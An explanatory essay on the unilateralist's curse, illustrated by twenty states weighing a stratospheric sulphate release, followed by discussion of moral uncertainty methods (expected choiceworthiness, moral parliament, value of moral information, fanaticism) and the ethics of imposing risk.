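The low figures for terrible initiatives in the right-hand column assume that errors follow a bell curve, but the physicists Bailey studied made large errors far more often than a bell curve predicts. Their measurements in particle physics differed by more than three standard uncertainties 7.5 per cent of the time. If half that proportion of states overestimated the release by more than three units, the chance that at least one of twenty would go ahead with the worst initiative in the table would be 53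 per cent instead of 2.7 per cent. The comparison between particle physics and climate policy is rough, but there is little reason to think that governments make fewer large errors than physicists.

Better judgment reduces the problem without removing it. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, a blog post about campaigning on behalf of AI systems that might have minds, gives the example of ten organisations that each judge a hard case correctly 90 per cent of the time. The chance that all ten get it right is about 35 per cent. If each organisation checked its own plans for flaws and had outsiders check them too, and together these checks cut its error rate to 3 per cent, the chance would rise to about 74 per cent.

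The post also points out that real parties differ in reliability. Those who judge badly will wrongly go ahead more often, and will probably carry out the initiative badly too. The problem also remains when more than one party is needed to go ahead. If a release needed any two of the twenty states, and V were −1, the chance of a wrongful release would still be 85 per cent.

### The winner's curse

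Economists have long known of a similar problem in auctions. Several companies bid for something that would be worth the same to any of them, such as the right to drill in an oilfield. Each company estimates the value, and the one with the highest estimate wins. Even if the estimates are accurate on average, the highest is probably too high, so the winner pays too much. This is the *winner's curse*, and it gets worse with more bidders.

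Bidders can protect themselves by bidding less than their estimate, which economists call *bid shading*. A sensible company asks what it would think the oilfield was worth if it learned it had won, since winning means that every rival thought the field was worth less.

A company that keeps overpaying loses its own money until it either learns or goes bankrupt. The twentieth state would get no second try, and most of the harm from its error would fall on other people. We should therefore be cautious about inferring from the behaviour of experienced bidders that governments will correct for the curse. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online essay, cites 2003 work by Hendricks and colleagues in which companies bidding in federal auctions behaved impressively rationally. It also cites a 2000 study of juries by Guarnaschelli and colleagues. When a jury must be unanimous to convict,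 any juror can block a conviction, so each is a potential spoiler. Individual jurors seemed to take this into account, though the theory predicted the verdicts of whole juries less well.

Direct experiments on lone action are less encouraging. Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, ran eight experiments with 1,518 people, in which any one person could impose a risky event on everybody. Some participants were elected policymakers, doctors, judges, lawyers and AI researchers who responded to scenarios, and others were members of the public who played games for money. Those who could impose the event had the same goal but different information about whether it would serve that goal. People often imposed the event when it looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which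 sometimes stopped them from imposing events that looked good. This reluctance was usually too weak to keep people from imposing the event too often. It helped most when only a few people could impose the event and they knew the stakes were high.

Baldava's *Unilateralist* describes and simulates one of the games, in which a group has to open one of two boxes and only one holds a prize. The group opens box A unless at least one member insists on box B. Each member gets a private hint that is between 51 and 100 per cent reliable, and decides how reliable a hint must be before insisting on B. In Baldava's approximation of the data, players in groups of three demanded about 76 per cent, close to the best level of 75. In groups of forty they should have demanded about 96 per cent, but they demanded only 77. The exact numbers deserve little trust, because Baldava fitted these curves for a course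 and Lewis and colleagues did not report them as results. They do fit the general finding that people are cautious about being responsible but don't become much more cautious when more others could act.

### Raising the bar for action

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which parties in a unilateralist situation should become less ready to act or block alone, by just enough to remove the curse. A party can follow it as the sensible bidder does, by asking how good the initiative would be if its own estimate turned out to be the highest, and going ahead only if the answer is still favourable. A potential spoiler should instead assume that its estimate is the lowest.

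In practice, this means requiring a higher estimate before acting. Calculating how much higher requires an assumption about how good such initiatives tend to be before anyone investigates. In the example that Bostrom and colleagues give, V and the errors in estimating it each follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. A single party should then act on any estimate above zero. If two parties can act, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, above 1. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 1.5 for ten parties and 1.8 for twenty.

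The twentieth state estimates that a release would save 92,000 lives on balance. If only one other state were able to act, it would need an estimate of 54,000 and could go ahead. With twenty states able to act, it needs about 184,000, twice its actual estimate.

This caution sacrifices surprisingly little benefit. If all twenty states use the higher bar, a release with V = −1 has about a 4 per cent chance of going ahead, down from 97 per cent, while one with V = +1 still has a 99 per cent chance. Only one state has to find a good proposal excellent for it to go ahead, and among twenty states one almost certainly will. The higher bar is more likely to block proposals that are only slightly beneficial, but the world also loses less when those do not go ahead.

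The calculation requires each party to know a lot:

- how many others could act;
- how large everyone's errors tend to be, and whether they are independent;
- how good such initiatives usually are;
- what rule the others are following.

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do this in most real cases. They add that the value of an initiative seldom comes as a single number.

A rough version may still be useful, because some of these inputs matter less than others. A state that thinks ten states can act, when twenty can, will set its bar at 1.5 instead of 1.8, which is a modest mistake. Misjudging the size of its own errors is more serious. If it believes its estimates are typically within 20,000 lives of the truth when they are really within 100,000, it will set the bar far too low. The evidence on overprecision suggests it will make this second mistake.

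The rule the other states follow matters most. If each acts only on an estimate above 1.8, their refusals show only that none of them thought the release was excellent. But if they would act on any estimate above zero, all nineteen must have thought it harmful. The twentieth state's own estimate would then have to be around 15 units, or 1.5 million lives, for a release to be worth the risk.

### What nineteen refusals show

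A simpler version of the problem, used in *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, shows how quickly refusals add up. An initiative is either good or bad, and each is equally likely. Each of n parties gets an independent impression, which is correct with probability p. If one party has a favourable impression and all the others have unfavourable ones, the chance that the initiative is good is:

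P(good) = 1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^(n − 2))

The exponent is n − 2 because the one favourable impression cancels one of the n − 1 unfavourable ones. With three parties that are each right 75 per cent of the time, the lone optimist has a 25 per cent chance of being right. With twenty parties that are each right only 60 per cent of the time, the chance is about one in 1,500.

However, a government may refuse for reasons other than an unfavourable impression of a release. It may find the release too expensive, fear the neighbours' reaction, or have promised not to go ahead. Once the twenty states have a moratorium, nineteen may be keeping it only because they agreed to, in which case their restraint is no evidence about the merits of a release. The twentieth state should therefore find out what the others estimated and why, instead of counting how many held back.

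Silence is even harder to interpret. In 1939, as Bostrom and colleagues recount, the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it used up, so a chain reaction and an enormous explosion might be possible. He assumed, correctly, that other scientists were doing similar experiments. At first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and by confiding in colleagues he set off the British bomb project. If other physicists were silent, they might have judged disclosure to be too dangerous, but they might also not have noticed the extra neutrons. Only in the first case would their silence have been a reason for Rotblat to doubt himself. (He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.)

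The formula also assumes that the nineteen reached their opinions independently. If they all relied on the same climate model, their opinions in effect count as one. The twentieth state then has one unfavourable opinion to weigh against its own favourable one, and if the two are equally reliable, the chance that a release is good is back to 50 per cent. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* gives the example of a population in which 90 per cent of people share a religion and get their opinions on some topic from the same guru, so that counting each person's opinion separately would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

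Shared errors weaken the curse as well as the evidence from refusals. If all twenty states made the same error, they would all act or all hold back, and the chance of a wrongful release with V = −1 would be 16 per cent, the same as for a single state. If half the variance in each state's error came from a common source, the chance would be about 65 per cent, compared with 97 per cent if the errors were independent. So a state with good evidence that the others copied one another can reasonably lower its bar for acting. It should also check whether its own scientists are independent of the others, or have only added an optimistic assumption to the model everyone uses.

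### Should disagreement change the state's mind?

So far, the twentieth state has had to guess at the others' reasons. If the twenty governments could talk frankly, one might expect their disagreement to disappear. Suppose that two perfectly rational people started with the same probabilities but have since seen different evidence. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if each knows the other's current probability for some claim, knows that the other knows hers, and so on without end, then the two probabilities must be equal.

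The idea is that a rational person's opinion is evidence of what she has seen. If another state's scientists put the chance of disaster at one in a thousand, they presumably have a reason, even if it is secret. The twentieth state should adjust its estimate, the other state should respond to that adjustment, and they should continue until neither can learn more from the other's estimate. The final estimate need not be halfway between the two opening ones. For example, two people who start at 50 per cent and each become 70 per cent confident on independent evidence should both end up at about 84 per cent.

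If the twenty states have talked honestly and still disagree, at least one of Aumann's conditions must have failed. Bostrom and colleagues find the assumption of identical starting probabilities especially doubtful. For instance, some governments may have started with more faith in technology than others, and the theorem can't be used to decide whose starting point was better. Governments also have reasons to misstate their estimates, which makes it hard for others to learn from them.

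Philosophers disagree about what to do when these conditions fail. They usually discuss *epistemic peers*, people who are equally well informed and equally good at judging the question. On the *conciliatory* view, one should move towards a dissenting peer's opinion, perhaps all the way to the middle. Suppose two equally good teams study the same data, and one finds that a release would save 92,000 lives while the other finds that it would cause 100,000 deaths. Before comparing results, each team would have said that if they disagreed, either was equally likely to be wrong. Now that they do disagree, neither team can count its own answer as new evidence that the other is wrong.

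Those who take a *steadfast* view reply that if one team reasoned correctly, the data support its answer, and another team's mistake doesn't change the data. They also point out that philosophers disagree about the conciliatory view itself, so anyone who holds it should become less confident in it, which seems a strange thing for a correct view to require.

The strangeness is real but doesn't help the twentieth state much. A team that has reasoned badly usually feels just as sure as one that has reasoned well, so a government can't reliably follow the advice to "stand firm if you are right". It would be better to ask whether the state has a reason to trust itself more that doesn't depend on the disputed conclusion. It might have found a specific error in the model the others use, or have data from a recent volcanic eruption that they haven't seen. Having looked carefully isn't enough, because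 the others have done that too. If the state does have such a reason, the others are not its peers on this question, and even the conciliatory view allows it to give its own estimate more weight.

A state that keeps its opinion when others disagree can still let the group decide what it does, as a later section explains.

### When the others have thought of this too

The curse arises in the model because each party acts on its own estimate and ignores what the others' inaction would mean. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that fully rational parties would not do this, so it is misleading to say that the curse afflicts any group of well-meaning people.

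Suppose one of the scientists with the airborne form of HIV thinks that publishing would be good. Her decision matters only if nobody else publishes, and in that case the others must all think it a bad idea, so she is probably wrong and should keep quiet. But the others can follow the same reasoning and keep quiet whatever they think. Their silence then shows nothing, so she should trust her own judgment and publish. But if everyone reasons that way too, the others' silence is again evidence against publishing, and she should keep quiet after all.

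The way out of this circle is for each scientist who favours publication to publish only with some probability, as if by drawing lots. That probability has to be low enough that the others' silence is only weak evidence against publishing, but high enough that it is still some evidence. With fifteen scientists whose impressions are 75 per cent accurate, and with both kinds of mistake equally bad, each one who favours publication should publish with a probability of about 15 per cent.

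On these assumptions, the essay's formulas give a harmful paper about a 43 per cent chance of being published, compared with 99 per cent if each scientist simply acts on her impression. As the group grows, that chance levels off at about 42 per cent instead of approaching certainty, so the essay is right that the curse is not inevitable. But a beneficial paper stays unpublished about 18 per cent of the time. If beneficial and harmful papers are equally common, the fifteen rational scientists make the wrong decision about 30 per cent of the time, whereas any one of them deciding for the whole group would be wrong 25 per cent of the time. A majority vote among the fifteen would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time. The essay calls rational unilateralists "rather lousy" and recommends collaboration.

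The raised bar worked better than this for the twenty states because their estimates could be more or less favourable, so each state could wait for a very favourable one. The scientists' impressions are all equally strong, so they can do no better than decide by chance whether to go ahead. In their notes, Bostrom and colleagues make the same point about parties that see only a red or a green light. Real parties can often tell a strong case from a weak one, but probably not as finely as the model of the twenty states requires.

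A party may also correct too much. Suppose the nineteen states have already raised their bars. If the twentieth then treats each refusal as a firm judgment that a release would do harm, it will be too cautious, and a good proposal might never go ahead. But Lewis and colleagues' experiments give little reason to expect other parties to have made the correction, at least when there are many of them. A state that is unsure whether the others have made it should ask them.

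### When institutions already correct for it

One party's decision is often only one step in a longer process. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but argues that existing institutions often keep the curse under control without anyone having to think about it. He thinks a single city is very unlikely to start cooling the planet over the rest of the world's objections, because countries usually settle such matters through long negotiations in which they exchange information and estimates.

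One of his examples is a researcher who uses a computer to search for malaria drugs and finds a promising molecule that may have side effects. Many competitors are searching too, so if she applied the model naively, she would raise her bar for passing the molecule on. But she should almost certainly pass it on, because drug development has many later stages meant to catch dangerous side effects. Society similarly gains when entrepreneurs try ideas that most people think are worthless, even though most of the ideas fail. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* adds that acting alone can do more good than harm when the harms are small and easy to reverse, or when the downsides fall on the person acting and everyone shares the benefits.

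Armstrong identifies three areas where institutions offer less protection. The first is *tail risks*, small chances of extreme harm. Societies prepare badly for such disasters because they are so rare. When critics challenged experiments that gave flu viruses dangerous new abilities, the researchers relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities. These are reasonable tools for ordinary research, but nobody had designed them for a possible pandemic. Data on tail risks is also scarce, so estimates depend heavily on each party's choice of model and vary widely, which makes the curse worse.

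Another category is areas with weak regulation. Armstrong's example is leaded petrol. Governments in the 1920s could not regulate pollution effectively, and nobody was in a position to catch the designer's mistake. The third category is new technologies, which governments seldom regulate in advance. A large company can release a product to many people at once, and if the product becomes popular, regulators may struggle to remove it even if it harms a large group. Armstrong thought in 2016 that future artificial intelligence would belong to all three categories.

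His argument consists mostly of examples, and "it feels very unlikely" is not strong evidence about what a desperate government would do during a famine. But the pattern makes sense, because institutions learn from past failures and so protect us least against kinds of failure that have not happened yet.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* disputes even the exceptions. It claims that where caution is needed, as with weapons technology, people already understand the harms, and that those who favour inaction should argue about specific harms instead of encouraging a natural human tendency to defer. The demand for specific arguments is fair, because the raised bar only sets how strong the specific case for a release has to be and can't show that the release would be harmful. But Lewis and colleagues found that people usually impose risky events too often, which is hard to reconcile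 with a general tendency to defer too much.

A sulphate release is both a tail risk and a new technology. The twentieth state can't reason like the malaria researcher, because no later stage would catch its mistake before the particles reached the upper atmosphere. The state would also be breaking the moratorium, which is the kind of international agreement that Armstrong expects to restrain such projects.

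## Allowing for the chance that one's values are wrong

In the earlier case, all twenty states know that a release would help people but wipe out a great many wild species. The twentieth state may still not know whether to go ahead, because it may not know how much a wild species matters. This is *moral uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about which moral view is correct rather than about the facts.

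More facts don't remove moral uncertainty. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes a hypothetical government that is considering a carbon tax. Its members know exactly how much poorer the tax will make people now alive and how much better off it will make people in the future. They still can't decide, because they don't know how to weigh the interests of future people against those of present ones.

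A government that feels sure of its values has reasons to be less sure. Ethical arguments are often long and subtle, and a single mistake can change the conclusion. Equally thoughtful people disagree about many moral questions. Since people are overconfident about most things that researchers can check, MacAskill and colleagues expect them to be overconfident about morality too. Nobody can test this directly without an agreed list of right answers, but changes of mind are some evidence for it. Someone who was 99 per cent sure of a moral view last year and has since abandoned it was probably too sure.

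Suppose the state is 70 per cent confident in a *people-only view*, on which only human beings matter, and 30 per cent confident in a *wildlife view*, on which wild species matter as well. One unit of value is now as good as saving 10,000 human lives, and not releasing anything counts as zero. On the people-only view, the release is worth +10. On the wildlife view, it is worth −40, because the benefits to people are still worth +10 but the loss of species is worth −50.

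### Weighing each view by one's confidence in it

The *choiceworthiness* of an option is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to a given moral view. MacAskill and colleagues argue that when people can compare choiceworthiness between views, they should choose the option with the highest *expected choiceworthiness*. This works like expected value, with one's confidence in each view in place of the probability of each outcome. For the release:

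0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−40) = 7 − 12 = −5

Since not releasing is worth zero, the state should refrain, even though it thinks a release is probably right. Releasing would be the better choice only if the state were more than 80 per cent confident in the people-only view.

One argument for this method is that it gives sensible answers in simpler cases. MacAskill and colleagues describe a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. The whole vial would bring the woman to a welfare level of 50, or the chimpanzee to 100. Half each would bring both to 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. Giving the whole vial to either patient therefore has an expected value of 50, while splitting it has an expected value of 73.5. On each view another option is slightly better than splitting,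 so Susan can be certain that splitting isn't the best option. It still seems the right choice for a conscientious doctor, because either alternative has a 50% chance of being a terrible mistake.

MacAskill and colleagues also argue that people should handle moral uncertainty as they generally handle factual uncertainty, by weighing outcomes by their probability. Their reason is that people can't always tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart. Someone may be unsure whether a chicken is a "person" in the sense that would make it wrong to eat, without knowing whether she lacks a fact about chickens or an understanding of what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to work out which it was before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

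### Following the likeliest view

A simpler approach is to find the moral view that seems most likely to be right and do what it permits. *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) defends a version of this. The twentieth state has most confidence in the people-only view, so under this approach it should go ahead with the release.

This approach doesn't require comparing how much is at stake on different views. Gustafsson and Torpman also argue that it makes people's choices consistent over time, whereas its main rivals either need a way to make such comparisons or are open to moral *money pumps*. A money pump is a series of trades that each look like an improvement but together leave someone back where she started, only poorer.

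For instance, a government might divide its confidence equally between three views that rank three plans differently, in a pattern that Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, borrow from the theory of voting:

| | View A | View B | View C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Full release | Small trial | No release |
| Second | Small trial | No release | Full release |
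| Worst | No release | Full release | Small trial |

If the government always prefers the plan that is more likely to be better, it will pay a little to switch from a full release to no release, because two of the three views favour the switch. For the same reason, it will pay again to switch from no release to a small trial, and a third time to switch from the small trial back to a full release. It will then have made three payments and ended up with the plan it began with. A government that stuck to one view's ranking would avoid this.

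Which view is most likely can depend on how one counts views. Suppose the state distinguishes three versions of the people-only view, which differ over how much weight to give people who haven't been born yet. It puts 25 per cent of its confidence in each of two versions and 20 per cent in the third. All three favour the release, but the wildlife view, at 30 per cent, is now the most likely single view. The state would have to cancel the release, although its opinion about the release hasn't changed.

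Gustafsson and Torpman answer that two views count as one if a person is certain she will never face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and colleagues reply that real people can rarely be certain of this, so their confidence will be split into small shares among many views. They imagine someone with 2 per cent confidence in utilitarianism, the view that one should produce the greatest total welfare. She divides the other 98 per cent equally among 98 versions of a view that gives priority to the worse off, because she isn't sure how much priority to give. She would have to follow utilitarianism even when all 98 versions agree that she should do something else.

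One could instead choose whichever *option* is most likely to be right, however many views support it. But neither approach accounts for how much is at stake, so the twentieth state would go ahead even if the release were worth −4,000 on the wildlife view instead of −40.

### Letting the views bargain

Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it. Newberry and Ord have since worked out this metaphor in more detail. In the twentieth state's parliament, 70 delegates represent the people-only view and 30 the wildlife view. The delegates can trade votes and propose compromises before voting.

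If the option with the most votes always won, the 70 could ignore the 30. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest that the delegates should believe they are voting in a lottery, in which an option with 30 per cent of the votes has a 30 per cent chance of winning. This gives the larger group a reason to bargain. The option with the most votes then wins after all, so that the state doesn't end up doing something that hardly any of the delegates support. (Real politicians would soon see through the trick, but imaginary ones needn't.)

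To predict what this parliament will do, one has to know not only the two confidence levels and the values of the release, but also which other options are available, which other decisions the delegates can trade votes on, and how much all of these matter under each view. If the only choice is between releasing and not releasing, the delegates have nothing to bargain over, so the 70 delegates vote for the release and it goes ahead.

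Now add a small release, which brings most of the benefits to people and does less damage to wildlife.

| Option | People-only view | Wildlife view | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | +10 | −40 | −5 |
| Small release | +8 | −20 | −0.4 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a deal, the delegates expect a 70 per cent chance of a full release, which is worth +7 to the people-only delegates and −28 to the wildlife delegates. The small release is better for both groups, at +8 and −20, so they have a reason to agree on it. Weighing the views by confidence instead narrowly favours no release. Newberry and Ord see the parliament's ability to find compromises as an advantage over maximising expected choiceworthiness, which tends to pick extreme options. That advantage is doubtful here, since the wildlife delegates accept serious harm only because the others outnumber them.

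A second decision could change the result again, even if nothing about the release itself changes. Suppose the small release isn't possible, but the government also has to decide whether to turn a forest into farmland, which is worth +30 on the people-only view and −1 on the wildlife view. If the delegates vote separately on the two proposals, the people-only side expects 7 from the release and 21 from the farmland, 28 in total. The wildlife side could offer to support the farmland if the people-only side drops the release. The people-only side would then get 30 for certain, and the wildlife side would lose 1 instead of an expected 28.7. Both sides do better under this deal, so the release would not go ahead.

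If the delegates consider decisions one at a time, they may choose a series of actions that is worse, on every view, than some other series. If they consider every choice the government will ever make together, nobody can work out what they would agree on. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense to decide how many choices to group together. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) draws on the mathematical theory of bargaining. That can make it clearer which deal the delegates would strike, but someone still has to decide which choices to put before them.

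### What it is worth to wait

So far the state has had to choose with its present doubts. Suppose that a delay costing one unit would reveal for certain which view is right. There is a 70 per cent chance that the state learns that only people matter, in which case it goes ahead and gains 10. Otherwise it learns that wildlife matters too, and refrains:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 − 1 = 6

Waiting is therefore worth 6, compared with −5 for acting now and 0 for never acting. MacAskill and colleagues calculate the value of moral information by subtracting the expected value of the best decision without it from the expected value of the best decision with it. Here those values are 0 and 7, before subtracting the loss from delay, so the state should accept any delay that causes a loss of less than 7.

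The whole benefit of an inquiry comes from the chance that it will change what the state does. In this case the state would refrain without an inquiry, but will probably go ahead if it holds one. A state that has already made up its mind gains nothing from an inquiry and is still delayed by it. If the state would learn nothing in the meantime, it also wastes the unit.

No inquiry will settle a moral question for certain. Suppose instead that this one has a probability r of pointing to the correct view, whichever view that is, and that the state goes ahead only if it points to the people-only view. The value of waiting is then:

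0.7 × r × 10 − 0.3 × (1 − r) × 40 − 1 = 19r − 13

If an inquiry is right 90 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 4.1. At 75 per cent it is worth only 1.25, and below about 68 per cent the state would do better to drop the release without an inquiry.

MacAskill and colleagues find a similar pattern in an example about a charitable foundation with 10 million dollars to give away. Its leader can pay for malaria nets or for a campaign to free hens from cages, and she is 99 per cent sure that the hens' conditions don't matter morally. On their figures, knowing the truth for certain would be worth 3.7 million dollars to her. If the philosophical literature is right 90 per cent of the time, learning what it supports is worth about 2.3 million. At 75 per cent it is worth about 300,000, and at 70 per cent it is worth nothing, because she would buy the nets whatever she read.

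People can estimate how much an inquiry would teach them from how often earlier study has changed their minds, and how much difference that made. A government that has barely thought about wild species could learn a lot in a year. But it shouldn't expect to settle the matter, because moral disagreements often seem both reasonable and intractable, as Barrett and Schmidt (2024) observe in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*.

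Waiting is also valuable here because nobody can bring back an extinct species. If the state could start a release, learn which view was right, and stop before any species died out, it would have less reason to wait, because it could cool the planet in the meantime. The calculation also assumes that the state can carry out the same release later, though some delays are themselves dangerous, as a later section discusses.

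### Comparing what is at stake on different views

The result of −5 depends on a unit of value meaning the same thing on both views. Some philosophers doubt that such comparisons make sense. Brian Hedden, whom MacAskill and colleagues quote, imagines someone who is unsure whether total or average happiness matters. She can increase the world's population from 6 to 24 billion, but doing so would halve average happiness. If a unit of total happiness on one view is worth the same as a unit of average happiness on the other, she should do it unless she is more than 99.9999999916 per cent confident that the average is what matters. Hedden thinks this conclusion is crazy, and he found no other way of matching the units that solved the problem.

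MacAskill and colleagues reply that hard cases don't show that every comparison is impossible. If two views agree about human beings and disagree only about whether other animals matter too, it is natural to assume that a human life has the same value on both. The twentieth state's two views differ only in this way, and the figure of −40 relies on that assumption.

However, they also admit that more than one comparison can be natural. Someone who thinks an animal's welfare counts for a ten-thousandth of a human's might come to believe that the two count equally. She could conclude that animals matter 10,000 times more than she thought, or that humans matter 10,000 times less. Eating chicken is a grave moral risk only in the first case. Similarly, the state might reach the wildlife view by deciding that human lives matter less. If a human life is worth a tenth as much on the wildlife view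 as on the people-only view, and the loss of species is still five times as important as the benefits to people, the release is worth −4 on the wildlife view. Its expected choiceworthiness is then +5.8, so the state should go ahead.

MacAskill and colleagues think a decision-maker may divide its confidence between such comparisons. If the state divides its 30 per cent equally between −40 and −4, the release is worth +0.4, almost the same as doing nothing.

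One proposal for views that can't be compared at all is to rescale both so that their values have the same *variance*, a measure of spread. Each view then has influence in proportion to the state's confidence in it. With only two options, releasing and not releasing, the gap in value between them becomes equally large on both views, so the view held with 70 per cent confidence prevails and the state should release. A 30 per cent chance that a release is wrong is therefore not enough to justify refraining. The state also needs a reason to think that a wrongful release would be a bigger mistake than failing to cool the planet would be if only people matter.

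### Unlikely views with enormous stakes

Once the stakes on each moral view are taken into account, a very unlikely view may dominate the decision. Suppose the state has 0.1% confidence in a view on which deliberately changing the sky is so terrible that its value is −1,000,000. That view alone contributes −1,000 to the expected choiceworthiness of a release, which outweighs everything else. Philosophers call this problem *fanaticism*.

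In a more extreme version that MacAskill and colleagues discuss, a man called Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is almost certain that he should, but he has a little confidence in a view on which lying is infinitely wrong. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is still infinite, so he apparently has to let the ten people die. He can't avoid this by giving the view a probability of zero, because then no evidence could change his mind. He should also have some confidence in a view on which it is infinitely wrong not to save the ten. The expected choiceworthiness of both options is then undefined, so he can't use it to choose between them.

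Their main reply is that factual uncertainty leads to the same problem. There is some chance that going to church is the only way into an infinitely good heaven, and nobody has a fully satisfactory way to handle that either. They expect that whatever solves the problem for facts will also solve it for values. This defends the analogy between the two kinds of uncertainty, but it doesn't help someone who has to act before a solution is found. They also suggest that some absolute prohibitions might only rank options, without implying how much worse one is than another.

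The moral parliament is less open to fanaticism, because a view held with one in a thousand confidence gets only one delegate in a thousand, however high the stakes would be if it were true. But the parliament can rank one option above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first, as in the example of the government with three plans. Newberry and Ord cite a result by Nick Beckstead that any way of handling uncertainty is too reckless, too timid or open to this kind of inconsistency.

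None of this discredits the twentieth state's original reason to refrain. The state thinks the view on which acting does harm has a 30 per cent chance of being right, which is not remote, and the harm on that view is only four times as large as the benefit on the other. The state should be more suspicious of its reasoning if its decision depends on a view it hardly believes.

### Whether moral doubt matters at all

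Some philosophers think the state's confidence in different moral views has no bearing on what it ought to do. In *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty*, Elizabeth Harman (2015) considers someone who is 90 per cent sure that an action is morally required and that failing to do it would be only slightly wrong, but who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the action is deeply wrong. Harman argues that if the action is in fact required, this person should do it, even though it is natural to think she should play safe. On this account, the twentieth state should release the particles if morality in fact requires it, and refrain if releasing them is in fact wrong.

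Harman argues that if what people ought to do depended on their moral beliefs, a false moral view would be an excuse. A leader who carried out a massacre, certain that it was right, would have done what he ought to do. Another critic, Brian Weatherson, objects that weighing one's chances of acting wrongly is a kind of fetishism, because a good person cares about helping people and keeping promises rather than about "doing right" as such.

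MacAskill and colleagues answer Weatherson that a good person can care both about other people and about whether her actions are wrong. If she didn't care at all whether her actions were wrong, learning that something she did was wrong would give her no reason to change. They answer Harman that someone who is certain has an excuse only if she has done her best to find out what is right, which the leader plainly hasn't. Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, also replies to Harman, and proposes that what counts is how confident a person *should* be given her evidence, not how confident she is. On this view, if a government was sure wildlife didn't matter because it had never considered the question, its certainty wouldn't count in its favor.

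Harman's account is more useful to someone judging the state afterwards than to the state itself. A state that doesn't know which moral view is correct can't follow the advice to do what the correct view requires. Suppose it could cool the planet by either of two methods, with the same cost and the same benefits to people, but only one of them would wipe out species. If wildlife doesn't in fact matter, Harman's account gives the state no moral reason to choose the harmless method. Yet if the state thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that wildlife does matter, it would surely be reckless to choose the other method, since it has nothing to gain by taking the risk.

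### When refraining might be the grave wrong

The example has so far favoured caution because refraining was worth zero on every view, which is seldom true of real decisions. MacAskill and colleagues criticise earlier philosophers for arguing from moral uncertainty that abortion is too risky without considering the moral risks of the alternative. Raising a child takes money that could save other people's lives, and on some views letting those people die is as bad as killing them. Someone who considers only one way she might be acting wrongly can easily miss a worse one.

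Suppose the state moves 10 per cent of its confidence from the people-only view to a *rescue view*, which holds that a country commits a grave wrong, worth −100, if it can protect people from deadly heat but never does. The delay still loses one unit of value and reveals which view is correct.

| Option | People-only view (60%) | Rescue view (10%) | Wildlife view (30%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
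|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | +10 | +10 | −40 | −5 |
| Never release | 0 | −100 | 0 | −10 |
| Wait, then decide | +9 | +9 | −1 | +6 |

The wildlife view is as likely as before, but releasing now is better than never releasing. Waiting is still better than either, even if delay is much worse on the rescue view because people die in the meantime. If delay subtracted 50 on that view instead of 1, waiting would still be worth +1.1. Moral uncertainty therefore gives the state a stronger reason to delay a release than to rule one out forever, provided it can expect to learn something.

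A further reason for caution applies specifically to acting alone. If any of the twenty states can go ahead, the one that does will tend to be the one whose values most favour a release, just as it tends to be the one with the most optimistic forecast. If each state independently had a 10 per cent chance of making a moral mistake large enough to cause a wrongful release, there would be an 88 per cent chance that at least one would make such a mistake. A norm against acting alone would protect the world from such a state.

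The norm against acting alone gives less protection against mistakes that governments share, and moral mistakes are often shared. Twenty governments that all care only about people will agree to a release without any of them having to act alone. And if the norm lets any state veto a release, a state with mistaken values could block one that should go ahead.

Moral uncertainty best supports a pause in which the states examine the question and are then willing to change their minds. In the last table, such a moratorium is worth +6. If the states would keep it whatever they learned, it amounts to never releasing and is worth −10, which is worse than letting the twentieth state go ahead now.

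## Asking whether one may impose the risk at all

Suppose the twentieth state is right that a release has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone and that the cooling would save 100,000 lives, and suppose nobody disputes the state's values. The release would still expose eight billion people to a risk of death that most of them have not accepted. A surgeon who correctly judges that an operation would help her patient wrongs him if she operates without asking, and the state might wrong people in the same way.

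*Consequentialists*, who judge actions only by how good their results are likely to be, would deny this. If the release is expected to save 92,000 lives on balance, they think no one has any further complaint. Their opponents have to explain what the complaint is without assuming that the state has made a mistake.

### A right not to be put at risk

The simplest explanation is that people have a right not to have risks of harm imposed on them. McCarthy (1997) defends this claim, which he calls the Risk Thesis, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*. The thesis explains why playing Russian roulette on someone is wrong even if the gun doesn't fire.

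But such a right seems to forbid almost everything, since ordinary acts like driving to work nearly always put some tiny risk on strangers. According to *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem*, a strict version of the idea that people own their bodies threatens to forbid every fire unless everyone its smoke might affect agrees to it.

The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* discusses one possible reply, that a right has no force below some level of probability, but it is hard to decide where to set that level. Robert Nozick, an American philosopher who believed in strong natural rights, considered setting it lower for worse harms, so that an act would violate someone's rights if its expected harm to that person reached a fixed value. But defenders of natural rights usually think that stealing even a penny violates a right, so the fixed value could not be more than a penny. If a death counts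 as a loss of ten million dollars, a one in a billion chance of death is an expected loss of a penny, and most driving would still be forbidden.

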